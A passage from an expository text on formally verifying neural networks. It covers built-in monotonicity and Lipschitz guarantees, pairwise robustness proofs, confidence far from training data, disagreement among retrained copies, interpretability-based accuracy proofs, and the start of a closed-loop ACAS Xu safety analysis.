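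Monotonicity requires that the output never falls when a chosen input rises and the others stay the same (or, for some tasks, that it never rises). A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y.

Suppose a network f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and running it once shows that f(1) = 1. The inputs 1 and 3 are 2 apart, so f(3) can differ from f(1) by at most 2 and must lie between −1 and 3. If the network is also monotone, f(3) can't be less than f(1), which narrows the range to between 1 and 3.

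These requirements exclude networks B and C but not every wrong answer. A fourth network, F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), also returns x exactly between 0 and 1 and then stays flat:

| Network | Smallest Lipschitz constant | Monotone | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | 3 |
| B | 2 | no | −3 |
| C | 9 | no | −7 |
| F | 1 | yes | 1 |

A, B and F belong to the family ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(x − 1). For x > 1 the slope is 1 + a, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits a to between −2 and 0. Monotonicity narrows this to between −1 and 0. With both constraints, the output at x = 3 can still be anything from 1 to 3.

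Limiting the error also requires knowing something about the right answers. If the true relationship is itself monotone, changes no faster than its input and equals 1 at x = 1, then the right answer at x = 3 also lies between 1 and 3, and the network is wrong by at most 2. The range widens with distance, and at x = 101 it runs from 1 to 101, which is little help to anyone who needs a precise answer.

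### Building the property into the architecture

A designer can ensure that every model a pipeline returns is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. One way is to use a ReLU network whose weights are all zero or positive, though its biases may have either sign. Raising an input then can't lower the output of any unit in the first layer, so it can't lower any in the second layer, and so on up to the network's output. To keep each weight from becoming negative, the training program can adjust an unrestricted number v and use v² as the weight. If the output should be monotone in only some of the inputs, the first-layer weights on the other inputs can have either sign.

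These guarantees are the main exception to the rule that someone must examine each trained model. They come entirely from the design, so they hold on unfamiliar inputs for every seed and data set. For example, a network with non-negative weights is monotone even before training, when its weights are random.

The restriction can also exclude good models. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, the slope can increase as an input rises but can never decrease. Such a network can't represent F, in which the benefit grows with the dose and then levels off, even though F is monotone. Adding units that compute min(z, 0) solves this problem, since F(x) equals 1 + min(x − 1, 0) for every positive x. Monotonicity may also be the wrong requirement, as it would be for the drug that becomes toxic at high doses.

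A training program can build in a Lipschitz constant layer by layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so only the weighted sums can. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the network. If the program rescales each layer so that its norm is at most 1, every model it returns has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

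Multiplying the norms often overstates how sensitive a network is. For network B the two norms are √2 and √10, whose product is about 4.5, although B's output never changes more than twice as fast as its input. A guarantee also needs a method that approaches the norms from above, so that the program never underestimates them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that nobody can compute the norms exactly, and that power iteration, one way to estimate them, approaches the true value from below.

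A low Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy when the right answers change abruptly between nearby inputs. Suppose two training inputs are 0.1 apart and their right answers are 0 and 1. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must give them outputs within 0.1 of each other, so it is wrong by at least 0.45 on one of them, however long it trains.

Researchers also use Lipschitz constants to check individual networks after training. In the method Murray describes, a classifier gives each class a score, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the top score and another class's score. If the gap at an input is greater than L·ε, the other class's score stays below the top class's everywhere within distance ε of that input. The check takes milliseconds, and according to Murray, recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters, far more than any network in the verification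 competition.

The share of inputs certified depends heavily on the task. Murray tested an existing certifier of this type on three image classifiers. The certifier certified about 95 per cent of the test pictures of handwritten digits at a distance of 0.3, and the classifier labelled 98.4 per cent of the digits correctly. Murray's figures imply certification rates of about 80 per cent for pictures of clothing at a distance of 0.25 and about 47 per cent for CIFAR-10 pictures at 0.141.

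All these results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the scores.

### Shapes that clinicians expect

If a pipeline is underspecified, some of its equally accurate models may already have the desired shape, so requiring that shape may not reduce accuracy. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment.

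They surveyed five clinicians about how each feature should affect survival if the others stayed the same. From the answers and further discussion with a clinical colleague, they chose nine features, including age, tumour stage and prostate-specific antigen level, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They then trained one model with these constraints and one without. Both were sums of many small decision trees, not neural networks. Monotonicity is easy to build into such a model, because if no tree's output rises with tumour stage, their sum can't either.

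Although the unconstrained model was trained on data from 68,345 patients, its average predicted survival sometimes rose as tumour stage or antigen level increased, contrary to the clinicians' expectations. This happened even in ranges where data were plentiful. The constrained model showed no such rises, and both models had an AUC of 0.77 on held-out patients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died.

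To see whether this depended on the amount of data, Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds of model did about equally well with more. Their predictions still differed with the largest training sets. Performance fell when the researchers imposed constraints that contradicted clinical experience, so the data did rule out some shapes.

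This is good evidence that a well-chosen guarantee need not reduce held-out performance, but it comes from one data set and one type of model. Vallon and colleagues also trained a neural network that violated the expected pattern for tumour stage, but did not constrain it. The guarantee is also modest, because a model that predicted the same chance of survival for everyone would satisfy all nine constraints. Tumour stage was missing for 30 per cent of patients, and a rule about higher and lower stages doesn't restrict how the model treats a missing stage.

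Asking experts to inspect individual predictions is a weaker safeguard than a constraint, which applies to every patient whether or not a clinician would notice a violation. In a small experiment, six clinicians compared the two kinds of model on 216 patients, using charts of the features that had most influenced each prediction. The more the two models' explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to prefer the constrained model.

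### Relations between pairs of inputs

Checking monotonicity or a Lipschitz constant requires comparing the outputs for two inputs. Computer scientists call such requirements two-safety properties, because a violation consists of two runs of the program, each of which may look correct on its own. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for proving these properties of classifiers.

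They began with global robustness, which extends local robustness from the neighbourhood of one example to all pairs of nearby inputs. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to receive the same class. If inputs can vary continuously, only a classifier that gives every input the same class can meet this definition, and such a classifier is useless. Suppose a bank's network accepts one loan applicant and rejects another. We can turn the first applicant's numbers into the second's in steps no longer than ε, and the decision must change at one of those steps. The inputs before and after that step are within ε of each other but receive different classes, which violates the definition.

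Athavale and colleagues therefore take account of the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability in its softmax output. They require that, for all inputs x and x′,

if x and x′ are within ε of each other and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ receive the same class.

Decisions can still change between nearby inputs, but only where the network's confidence is low. To check this property with an ordinary verifier, the method joins two identical copies of the network into one that takes a pair of inputs. It also replaces the softmax with an approximation made of straight lines and allows for the approximation's error.

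The tests covered four small networks trained on public data about credit, income, reoffending and law students. The credit network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but it was proved robust above 0.75, even for large values of ε. The other three passed at every threshold above 0.5, and each check took less than a minute.

The same method can test fairness without anyone deciding who deserves credit. A network passes if changing a person's gender, age or ethnicity never changes a confident decision when the other inputs stay nearly the same. The credit network passed for gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The network that predicts reoffending failed for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, it failed at 0.99 and passed at 0.999, after a check that took almost three hours. That proof may cover few people or none, since it applies only to decisions in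 which the network is more than 99.9 per cent confident.

Proofs about pairs of inputs are harder than proofs about single inputs, and the early tools handled at most a few dozen units. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) raised that limit to 500 units with TwoSafe, a tool that directly tracks the difference between two runs. For example, if the function is 5x and two inputs between 0 and 1 are at most 0.01 apart, each output lies between 0 and 5, so bounding the outputs separately shows only that they differ by at most 5. Tracking the difference shows that they differ by at most 0.05.

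The largest network tested recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.001 in each reading, TwoSafe proved the requirement over the entire normalised input range in under three seconds, at confidence thresholds from 0.6 upwards. For changes of up to 0.01, it succeeded only at a threshold of 0.99. For these larger changes, a weaker requirement, which is violated only when two confident answers disagree, was provable at a threshold of 0.9 but had a counterexample at 0.6.

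The older tool ran out of memory on this network. On a smaller network for classifying particles at CERN, it reported several false counterexamples because its softmax approximation is very loose with more than two classes.

A proof described as "global" can also cover only part of the input space. The researchers tested a 300-unit ACAS Xu network too, and proved the original requirement at a threshold of 0.7 in nearly two hours. But they allowed three of the network's five inputs to vary only within narrow ranges, so the proof leaves out most possible encounters.

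Designers can build in some relations between a network's outputs for pairs of inputs. A network that does not receive an applicant's gender must give the same answer to a man and a woman whose other inputs match, whatever its weights are. The dosing network's inability to distinguish two kinds of patient was a defect, but here the inability is intentional. Leaving out gender doesn't rule out discrimination, because other inputs may indirectly reveal a person's gender. Designers can also average a network's outputs for a picture and its mirror image, so that any network must label both the same.

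### Training towards a property

If no design guarantees the property, or if the designs that do would exclude too many good models, developers can train a network towards the property instead. In certified training, the program computes the kind of bounds a verifier uses at each step, then adjusts the weights to fit the labels and tighten those bounds. This makes the property more likely to hold, but each finished model still needs its own check.

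For example, a designer may want a network of the form ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(x − 1) with a between −1 and 0. The designer can replace a with −1/(1 + e^(−v)) and train v instead. Every v gives an allowed value of a, so nobody has to check the result. If the designer only adds a penalty for values outside the range, training might stop at a = 0.02. The slope beyond x = 1 would then be 1.02, so the network would not have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

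Larger networks can fall much further short, as the competition's image classifiers did even though they were trained for provable robustness. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, researchers have found mismatches between what training optimises and what verifiers check, even for simple robustness properties. A low training loss may therefore reflect a slightly different property from the one the user needs.

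### Confidence far from the data

If a classifier reports low confidence on an unfamiliar input, a person or another system can take over. Ordinary ReLU classifiers often report high confidence instead. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the classifier's confidence approaches 100 per cent.

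This happens because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out in a given direction, units stop switching on or off, and every class score changes at a constant rate. The score with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others, so softmax gives that class a probability approaching 1.

If a classifier has one input x and two classes with scores ReLU(x) and 1, its confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(1 − x)), which is 73 per cent at x = 2, 98 per cent at x = 5 and more than 99.98 per cent at x = 10. If the training data lie between 0 and 2, the classifier is most confident far outside that range. For negative x, both scores are constant, so its confidence in the second class stays at 73 per cent. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no two scores have the same slopes in any linear piece. Hein and colleagues consider this a very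 weak condition for normally trained networks.

Averaging over several networks, or using a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, may not solve the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, for ReLU networks, other common measures also settle at fixed values as an input feature becomes extreme, so they can't continue to indicate greater uncertainty as the input moves further away.

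The theorem about confidence doesn't directly apply to pictures, because it concerns inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values can't. Hein and colleagues still found pictures of noise that received high confidence. They also trained the network to give low confidence on such pictures, which worked well in their tests but came with no guarantee.

They also proved that another type of classifier, the radial basis function network, does not have this defect. It gives each class k the score

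f_k(x) = Σ α_kl·exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples x_l. Every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data, so all the scores become equal and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes. It is within δ of that value once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(α/ln(1 + Kδ)),

where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, the confidence is at most 51 per cent for every input at least 2.5 away from all the training examples.

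Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to achieve the same for neural networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did so by combining an ordinary classifier with two estimates of how common an input is, one among the training data and one among unrelated data. Writing these densities as p_in and p_out, and the ordinary classifier's probability for class y as q(y|x), the combined probability with M classes is

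p(y|x) = (p_in(x)·q(y|x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

The result is close to the ordinary classifier's output when p_in is much larger than p_out, and close to 1/M when p_out is much larger. For example, with ten classes and p_out a hundred times p_in, a confidence of 99.9 per cent falls to about 11 per cent.

Both densities are sums of bell curves, and the theorem requires every curve for the unrelated data to be wider than every curve for the training data. Far enough from the training data, p_out is then always much larger than the other density, and the confidence approaches 1/M whatever the ordinary classifier outputs. The design guarantees this limit for every model that meets the width condition, but the distance required depends on the fitted curves, so a user has to calculate it for each model.

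The formula also limits the confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a given input. Meinke and Hein used this to find neighbourhoods around random noise in which their model's confidence was provably close to 1/M. They then searched the same neighbourhoods for pictures that would fool other detection methods. Each of those methods failed on at least one data set, although noise should be the easiest kind of input to recognise as unfamiliar.

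Later work reports that such guarantees can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a training method that provably detects unfamiliar pictures, with guarantees that reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 very little. Certified robustness on familiar pictures usually reduces accuracy much more. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A constraint on the second network ensures that the combined confidence falls as inputs move away from the data, and the paper reports no loss of test accuracy.

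Distance is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, though. A retinal photograph from a new camera may lie close to the training pictures by any of these measures, and a guarantee about distant inputs would then not cover it. In Meinke and Hein's design, low confidence also doesn't change which class scores highest, so a clinic that acts only on the top class would make the same decisions with or without the guarantee.

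## Proofs repeated across retrained copies

A proof about one trained network may not hold for a network from another training run. Several research groups have therefore trained the same small network many times and run proofs on every copy. Some wanted to identify the copies that would handle unfamiliar inputs well, and others wanted to know whether one proof strategy could work for all of them.

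### Measuring disagreement over a whole range

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, used a verifier to compare retrained copies on every input in a range, including those that a stress test would leave out. For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a range of inputs Ψ, they define the pairwise disagreement threshold as the smallest number α for which

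|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in Ψ.

The threshold for two networks is the largest difference between their outputs on any input in the range. To find it, the method joins the networks into one larger network that passes the same input to both. A verifier then checks whether any input in the range makes the outputs differ by at least a given amount. If one does, the threshold is at least that large, and if none does, it is smaller, so each check halves the interval in which the threshold can lie.

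Suppose we know that the outputs of networks A and B from the earlier examples differ by less than 10 on the range from 0 to 2. The verifier first proves that they never differ by 5 or more. It then finds that they can differ by 2.5 or more, since at x = 1.9, A returns 1.9 and B returns −0.8. The next two checks prove that they never differ by 3.75 or more, or by 3.125 or more, and the fifth finds that they can differ by 2.8125 or more. The largest difference must therefore lie between 2.8125 and 3.125. Its exact value is 3, at x = 2.

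A network's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with the other networks in the pool. Amir and colleagues discard the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recompute the scores among the rest, and repeat until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed. The procedure can be run without knowing the correct answers for the new range. It relies on the assumption that "successful decision rules are all alike", while unsuccessful ones fail in many different ways.

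### Results on four tasks

Amir and colleagues tried this on three control tasks and one arithmetic task. For each task, they trained copies that differed only in random seed, kept those that did well under training conditions, and specified a wider range of inputs.

- **Cartpole.** The network moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In training, the platform extended 2.4 units either side of the centre, and the new range allowed positions up to 10 units away.
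- **Mountain Car.** The network drives a car out of a valley to a flag. In the new conditions the flag stood further up the hill and the car started by rolling quickly the wrong way.
- **Aurora.** The network controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In training, it started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the link, and in the new conditions at up to 8 times, so the link lost far more data.
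- **Arithmetic.** The network receives ten numbers and must return the sum of the first two. The numbers lay between −10 and 10 in training and between −1,000 and 1,000 in the new range.

The researchers then tested every copy on inputs from the new range to see which ones failed. The last column of the table gives the probability that the same number of copies, chosen at random, would have included no failures.

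| Task | Copies | Failed in new range | Kept | Failures among those kept | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 2% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8% |

None of the four results is decisive alone, but if they are independent, the probability of getting them all by luck is about 1 in 60,000. Agreement was clearly related to success on these tasks. The procedure also discarded many good copies, including 7 of the 12 that could drive the car out of the valley, though this matters little to a developer who needs only one.

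The arithmetic result is weaker than it looks. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and built the pool from the five best and the five worst on the new range, leaving out the 40 in between. A developer could not build such a pool without already knowing how well each network does on the new range, which is what the procedure is supposed to find out. The middling networks would also have been harder to sort. The three selected networks were good only in relative terms. When the researchers tested them on 5,000 samples, their largest errors were between 57 and 85 in the new range, compared with less than 0.5 in the training range. Averaging the three networks' outputs reduced the largest error in the new range to 36.

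For Cartpole and Mountain Car, Amir and colleagues also used a modified measure of distance. It compares two networks only on inputs where both push in the same direction, leaving out those where one pushes left and the other right. The scores ranked the copies well, but they are not limits on how far two copies can differ.

Measuring disagreement with a verifier takes a lot of computation. The Aurora experiments required 24,000 verifier queries, 12 of which were still unresolved after 12 hours. The researchers therefore tried substitutes that need less computation. Comparing the copies on 1,000 random inputs selected the same three Cartpole networks, but in some versions of the Mountain Car and Aurora experiments it kept copies that failed. They also tried gradient attacks, which start from one input and repeatedly change it to increase the difference between two networks. These attacks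 can stop at a difference that is larger than any nearby but not the largest overall. For Cartpole, they underestimated the disagreement for 61 of the 120 pairs, and the procedure then kept at least one failing copy under every discarding rule the researchers tried. A few copies that fail only on rare inputs can appear to agree with the others unless the search covers the whole input range.

### When the correct copy is the odd one out

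The three small networks make it easy to test the assumption that correct copies agree. They are A(x) = ReLU(x), B(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) and C(x) = ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 2). Their task is to return x, and all three do so perfectly on the training range from 0 to 1.

| Range | A and B | A and C | B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
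| 0 to 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| −3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure works on the range from 0 to 2. It removes B first because B has the highest score, and the remaining two, A and C, are both right everywhere in that range.

On the range from 0 to 3, the procedure discards A, the only network that is right throughout. B and C both bend downwards, though at different points and rates, so their outputs are closer to each other than to A's. Without A, B and C each have a score of 4. The last two networks always have equal scores, because each score is the threshold between them. The procedure therefore stops as if the networks agreed, even though they return −3 and −7 at x = 3.

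On the range from −3 to 0, all three networks return 0, which is wrong for every negative input. Their scores are all zero, so the procedure cannot detect the error.

Real pipelines can produce shared errors too, such as those caused by surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions, or those on the sentence pairs that all 100 BERT models got wrong. In such cases, a copy with a high disagreement score might be the only one that had learned something better.

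Some tasks also have several good solutions. One controller may steer left around an obstacle and another may steer right, and both may be safe. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution and does not guarantee that the networks it selects are correct.

Whether failing copies resemble one another therefore has to be tested separately for each task. In these experiments they mostly did not. Among the discarded networks, two good ones disagreed on average 37 to 79 per cent as much as two bad ones, depending on the experiment. However, all the networks were small, and four tasks provide little evidence of how copies from another pipeline would fail.

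Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement. If two networks differ by α on some input and only one answer is right, at least one of them must be wrong by α/2 or more. On the range from 0 to 3, the difference of 10 between A and C means that at least one of them has an error of 5 or more, even if nobody knows the right answer. The proof does not identify which one, but in this case it is C, which is wrong by the full 10.

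### One argument for 151 copies

The verifier in those experiments measured how copies differ but did not prove that any of them was right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for retrained copies in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A copy's accuracy is the share of all possible four-number sequences that it answers correctly.

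Each of their proofs has two parts. A program reads a network's weights and calculates a number, and a mathematical argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers wrote the argument only once, because it covers every network of that architecture. But the number depends on the weights, so they had to run the program again for each copy. Each bound therefore guarantees the accuracy of only one model, though most of the human work behind it can be reused.

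The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. There are 64⁴ sequences of four numbers, or about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies that total by 64. To avoid running them all, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its weights.

The researchers examined one copy closely and found that it works in two steps. First, the attention component, which sets how much each number in the sequence influences the output, gives larger numbers much more weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Second, the network copies the numbers with the most weight into its output. Measurements on the other copies confirmed the same pattern in all 151.

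The network's structure allows a shorter proof. Attention takes a weighted average of what the numbers in the sequence contribute, so mixing different smaller numbers cannot do more harm than repeating the worst of them. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and one other. The amount of checking is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and longer sequences increase it only slightly.

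To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues avoided even these combinations by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately and adding the results. The sum is a valid bound, but it may combine worst cases that cannot occur in the same sequence. Interval bounds had the same problem on network B. An improved version separates the average effect of one part, combines it exactly with the other part, and uses the worst case only for the small remainder. The table gives results for four numbers.

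| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.15 points |
| At most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% | 0.9 points |
| Separate worst cases, improved | 2 million | 70.2% | 3.3 points |
| Separate worst cases, simple | 2 million | 34.9% | 8.0 points |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. The shorter proofs lose far more. The improvement that raised the average bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent depends on knowing which parts of the network hardly vary, so a better understanding of the network can partly make up for a shorter calculation.

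The last column shows how the seed affects the result. The copies' true accuracies are nearly identical, but their proven accuracies vary more as the proofs become shorter. Some of the shorter proofs treat the attention step as if it depended only on the size of each number. This is almost true of every copy, and the copies that fit the description more closely tend to have higher proven accuracies. In one family of proofs, closeness of fit explains about 41 per cent of the variation between copies. A low proven accuracy may therefore mean only that a copy fits the description less closely.

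### What an accuracy proof adds to a test

For sequences of four numbers, testing on random samples gives a higher lower bound on accuracy than the proof does, with less effort. If a network gets 99.9 per cent of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that its true accuracy is at least 98.7 per cent. The proof that checks three values at a time establishes an accuracy of only about 95 per cent, but it removes the small chance that the sample was misleading.

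The proof is also useful when the input distribution changes. It uses the weights and a description of the inputs, not sampled results, and Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions. A developer could then obtain a bound for a new distribution without collecting any data from it, provided that someone can describe that distribution exactly and define the right answer, both of which are easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers.

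The same method covers input spaces too large to test exhaustively. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3, an early large language model. The three-value proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

An accuracy bound is still an average, so it can miss failures on rare inputs. In these networks, the copying step reliably favours the right number only for values above about 7. About one in 7,000 sequences contains only numbers from 0 to 6. A network could fail on all of them and still have a true accuracy above 99.98 per cent, so even an exact proof of overall accuracy would not guarantee correct answers for a user whose inputs were all small.

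Larger networks pose a more basic difficulty. An explanation of a network is never exact, and the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 0.1 or less. But without information about the errors' directions, a proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a network with a single layer. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One option they suggest is to argue about typical errors instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

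### Copies that behave alike and work differently

One argument worked for all 151 transformers because they all followed the same procedure. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied a pipeline whose copies did not all follow the same procedure. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to carrying out one and then the other. There are 120², or 14,400, possible input pairs.

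The researchers trained 100 copies with one hidden layer. Running a copy on every pair took about two seconds, and the average accuracy was 100 per cent, so the copies' behaviour on the whole domain was already known. The proofs were meant to test whether the researchers' explanation of the networks was right.

According to that explanation, a network uses the symmetry of the task. An idealised network that fits the explanation exactly prefers the right answer by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so checking a single pair settles all of them. The proof then proceeds as follows:

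1. A program builds the idealised network from the weights of the real one.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible departure.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network's departures from it can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 12, the pair would not count, although the real network may well get it right.

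The program ran about three times as fast as checking every pair. For 45 of the 100 copies, it proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. For about half, it returned a bound of zero, which proves nothing. The average bound across all 100 copies was 50.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues examined the copies with poor bounds and found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for all hidden units varied, and in others, required units were missing. Among the 55 copies with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

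This reverses the usual picture of underspecification, because the pipeline settled the behaviour on every possible input but left open how the network produced it. A proof that relies on one mechanism therefore fails on equally accurate copies that use another. Every copy had the features that two earlier explanations of these networks describe, and only the failed proofs showed Wu and colleagues that their own understanding was incomplete. A proof based on one of those explanations gave a bound of zero for every copy.

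*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore classes such proofs as a method for judging explanations, since a more accurate and simpler explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. The method has so far produced guarantees for one-layer networks on tasks with exact mathematical definitions. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can be extended to larger models, and think the answer depends largely on whether people can learn to understand those models in enough detail.

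### Reusing a proof for another network

If a finished proof for one copy also worked for the next, there would be no need to run a full proof on every copy. Parts of the work can be reused, such as the specification, the argument that Gross and colleagues wrote, and the induction in the vancomycin proof. The calculation that depends on the weights is harder to reuse.

Researchers working on proof sharing have tried to reuse such calculations, mostly within a single network. Suppose a verifier that works layer by layer defines a box at a middle layer, which is a range of values for each unit. If it proves that every combination of values in the box leads to the right output, it can store the box as a template. For a later question about the same network, it first calculates the bounds up to that layer. If they fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining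 layers.

Network B has units u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1) and returns u − 3v. If u lies between 1.2 and 1.4 and v between 0 and 0.4, the output is at least 1.2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0. This box of values can serve as a template for proving that the output is never negative. For inputs between 1.25 and 1.35, u lies between 1.25 and 1.35 and v between 0.25 and 0.35. Both ranges fit inside the box, which proves the property for these inputs without further calculation.

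Another run of the same pipeline might return u − 4v. This copy also has zero error on the training range, and the same inputs still fit inside the template, but at x = 1.35 it returns −0.05. The template relied on B's output weights, so applying it to the new copy would "prove" something false. In larger networks, retraining usually changes the units themselves as well, so the fifth unit of a layer in one copy need not correspond to the fifth unit in another.

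Reusing proofs is unreliable even within one network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse on image classifiers trained by several methods, with questions about pictures in which a few pixels could take any value. With one template at each of two fixed layers, as in earlier work, between 0 and 89 per cent of the questions fitted a template, depending on the network and the type of bounds. Reuse made verification 1.9 times as fast in the best case and about 14 per cent slower in the worst, because there the verifier spent time comparing bounds with templates that hardly ever matched.

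Das and colleagues trace much of this variation to units that could be either on or off for a given question. A template that covers many questions must allow for every unit that is uncertain in any of them, so if these units differ from question to question, the template becomes too wide for the verifier to prove anything from it. Their tool samples some questions first and uses templates only where they seem likely to help. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method. According to the paper, earlier researchers also shared proofs between a network and its quantised versions, in which developers round the weights to save memory. Those versions have nearly the same weights as the original, unlike copies trained from different seeds.

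A disagreement threshold can also carry a result from one network to another. If a verifier has proved that N₁ never returns less than L on a range, and that N₂ never differs from N₁ by more than α there, then N₂ never returns less than L − α on that range. On the range from 0 to 2, A is never negative and the threshold between A and C is zero, so C is never negative either. The threshold between A and B is 3, so this method proves only that B never falls below −3, although its true minimum is −1.

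This method is sound for any two networks, but it saves work only in special cases. To find the threshold, the verifier has to analyse both networks joined together, which is usually harder than checking the second one alone. The result is also weak if the two differ widely, as retrained copies often do outside the training range. In the arithmetic experiment, even pairs of good networks among those discarded could differ by 180 on average.

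The method suits networks built to behave similarly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins a network in the same way to a circuit, a part of that network that should reproduce its behaviour on its own. A verifier is then used to prove that the two stay within a small tolerance of each other throughout the neighbourhoods of chosen pictures. Adding this tolerance to a bound proved for the circuit would give a bound for the whole network in those neighbourhoods. After retraining, the developer would have to find a circuit in the new copy and prove the match again.

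## Verified networks that still failed, and why

The ACAS Xu networks passed most of the checks that researchers wrote for them, but each check covers a single piece of advice. During an encounter, the system gives new advice every second, and each turn by the aircraft changes the situation for the next piece of advice, which engineers call a closed loop. A network can meet every requirement on single decisions and still lead an aircraft into a collision through a sequence of them.

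### ACAS Xu in flight

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the 45 networks with equations for the motion of two aircraft. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while they have also lost vertical separation.

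One way to analyse such a system is to compute forwards, second by second, every state the aircraft could reach. The computation usually has to allow some slack at each step, and the slack accumulates, so the result may include collisions that cannot happen. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the alternative, which is to find the states that could lead to a collision and check that the system never starts in one of them. Bak and Tran's version works as follows:

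1. Take a group of collision states and suppose that one piece of advice, such as "weak left", was in force during the last second.
2. Run the equations of motion backwards for one second with that turn. This gives the states in which the aircraft must have been.
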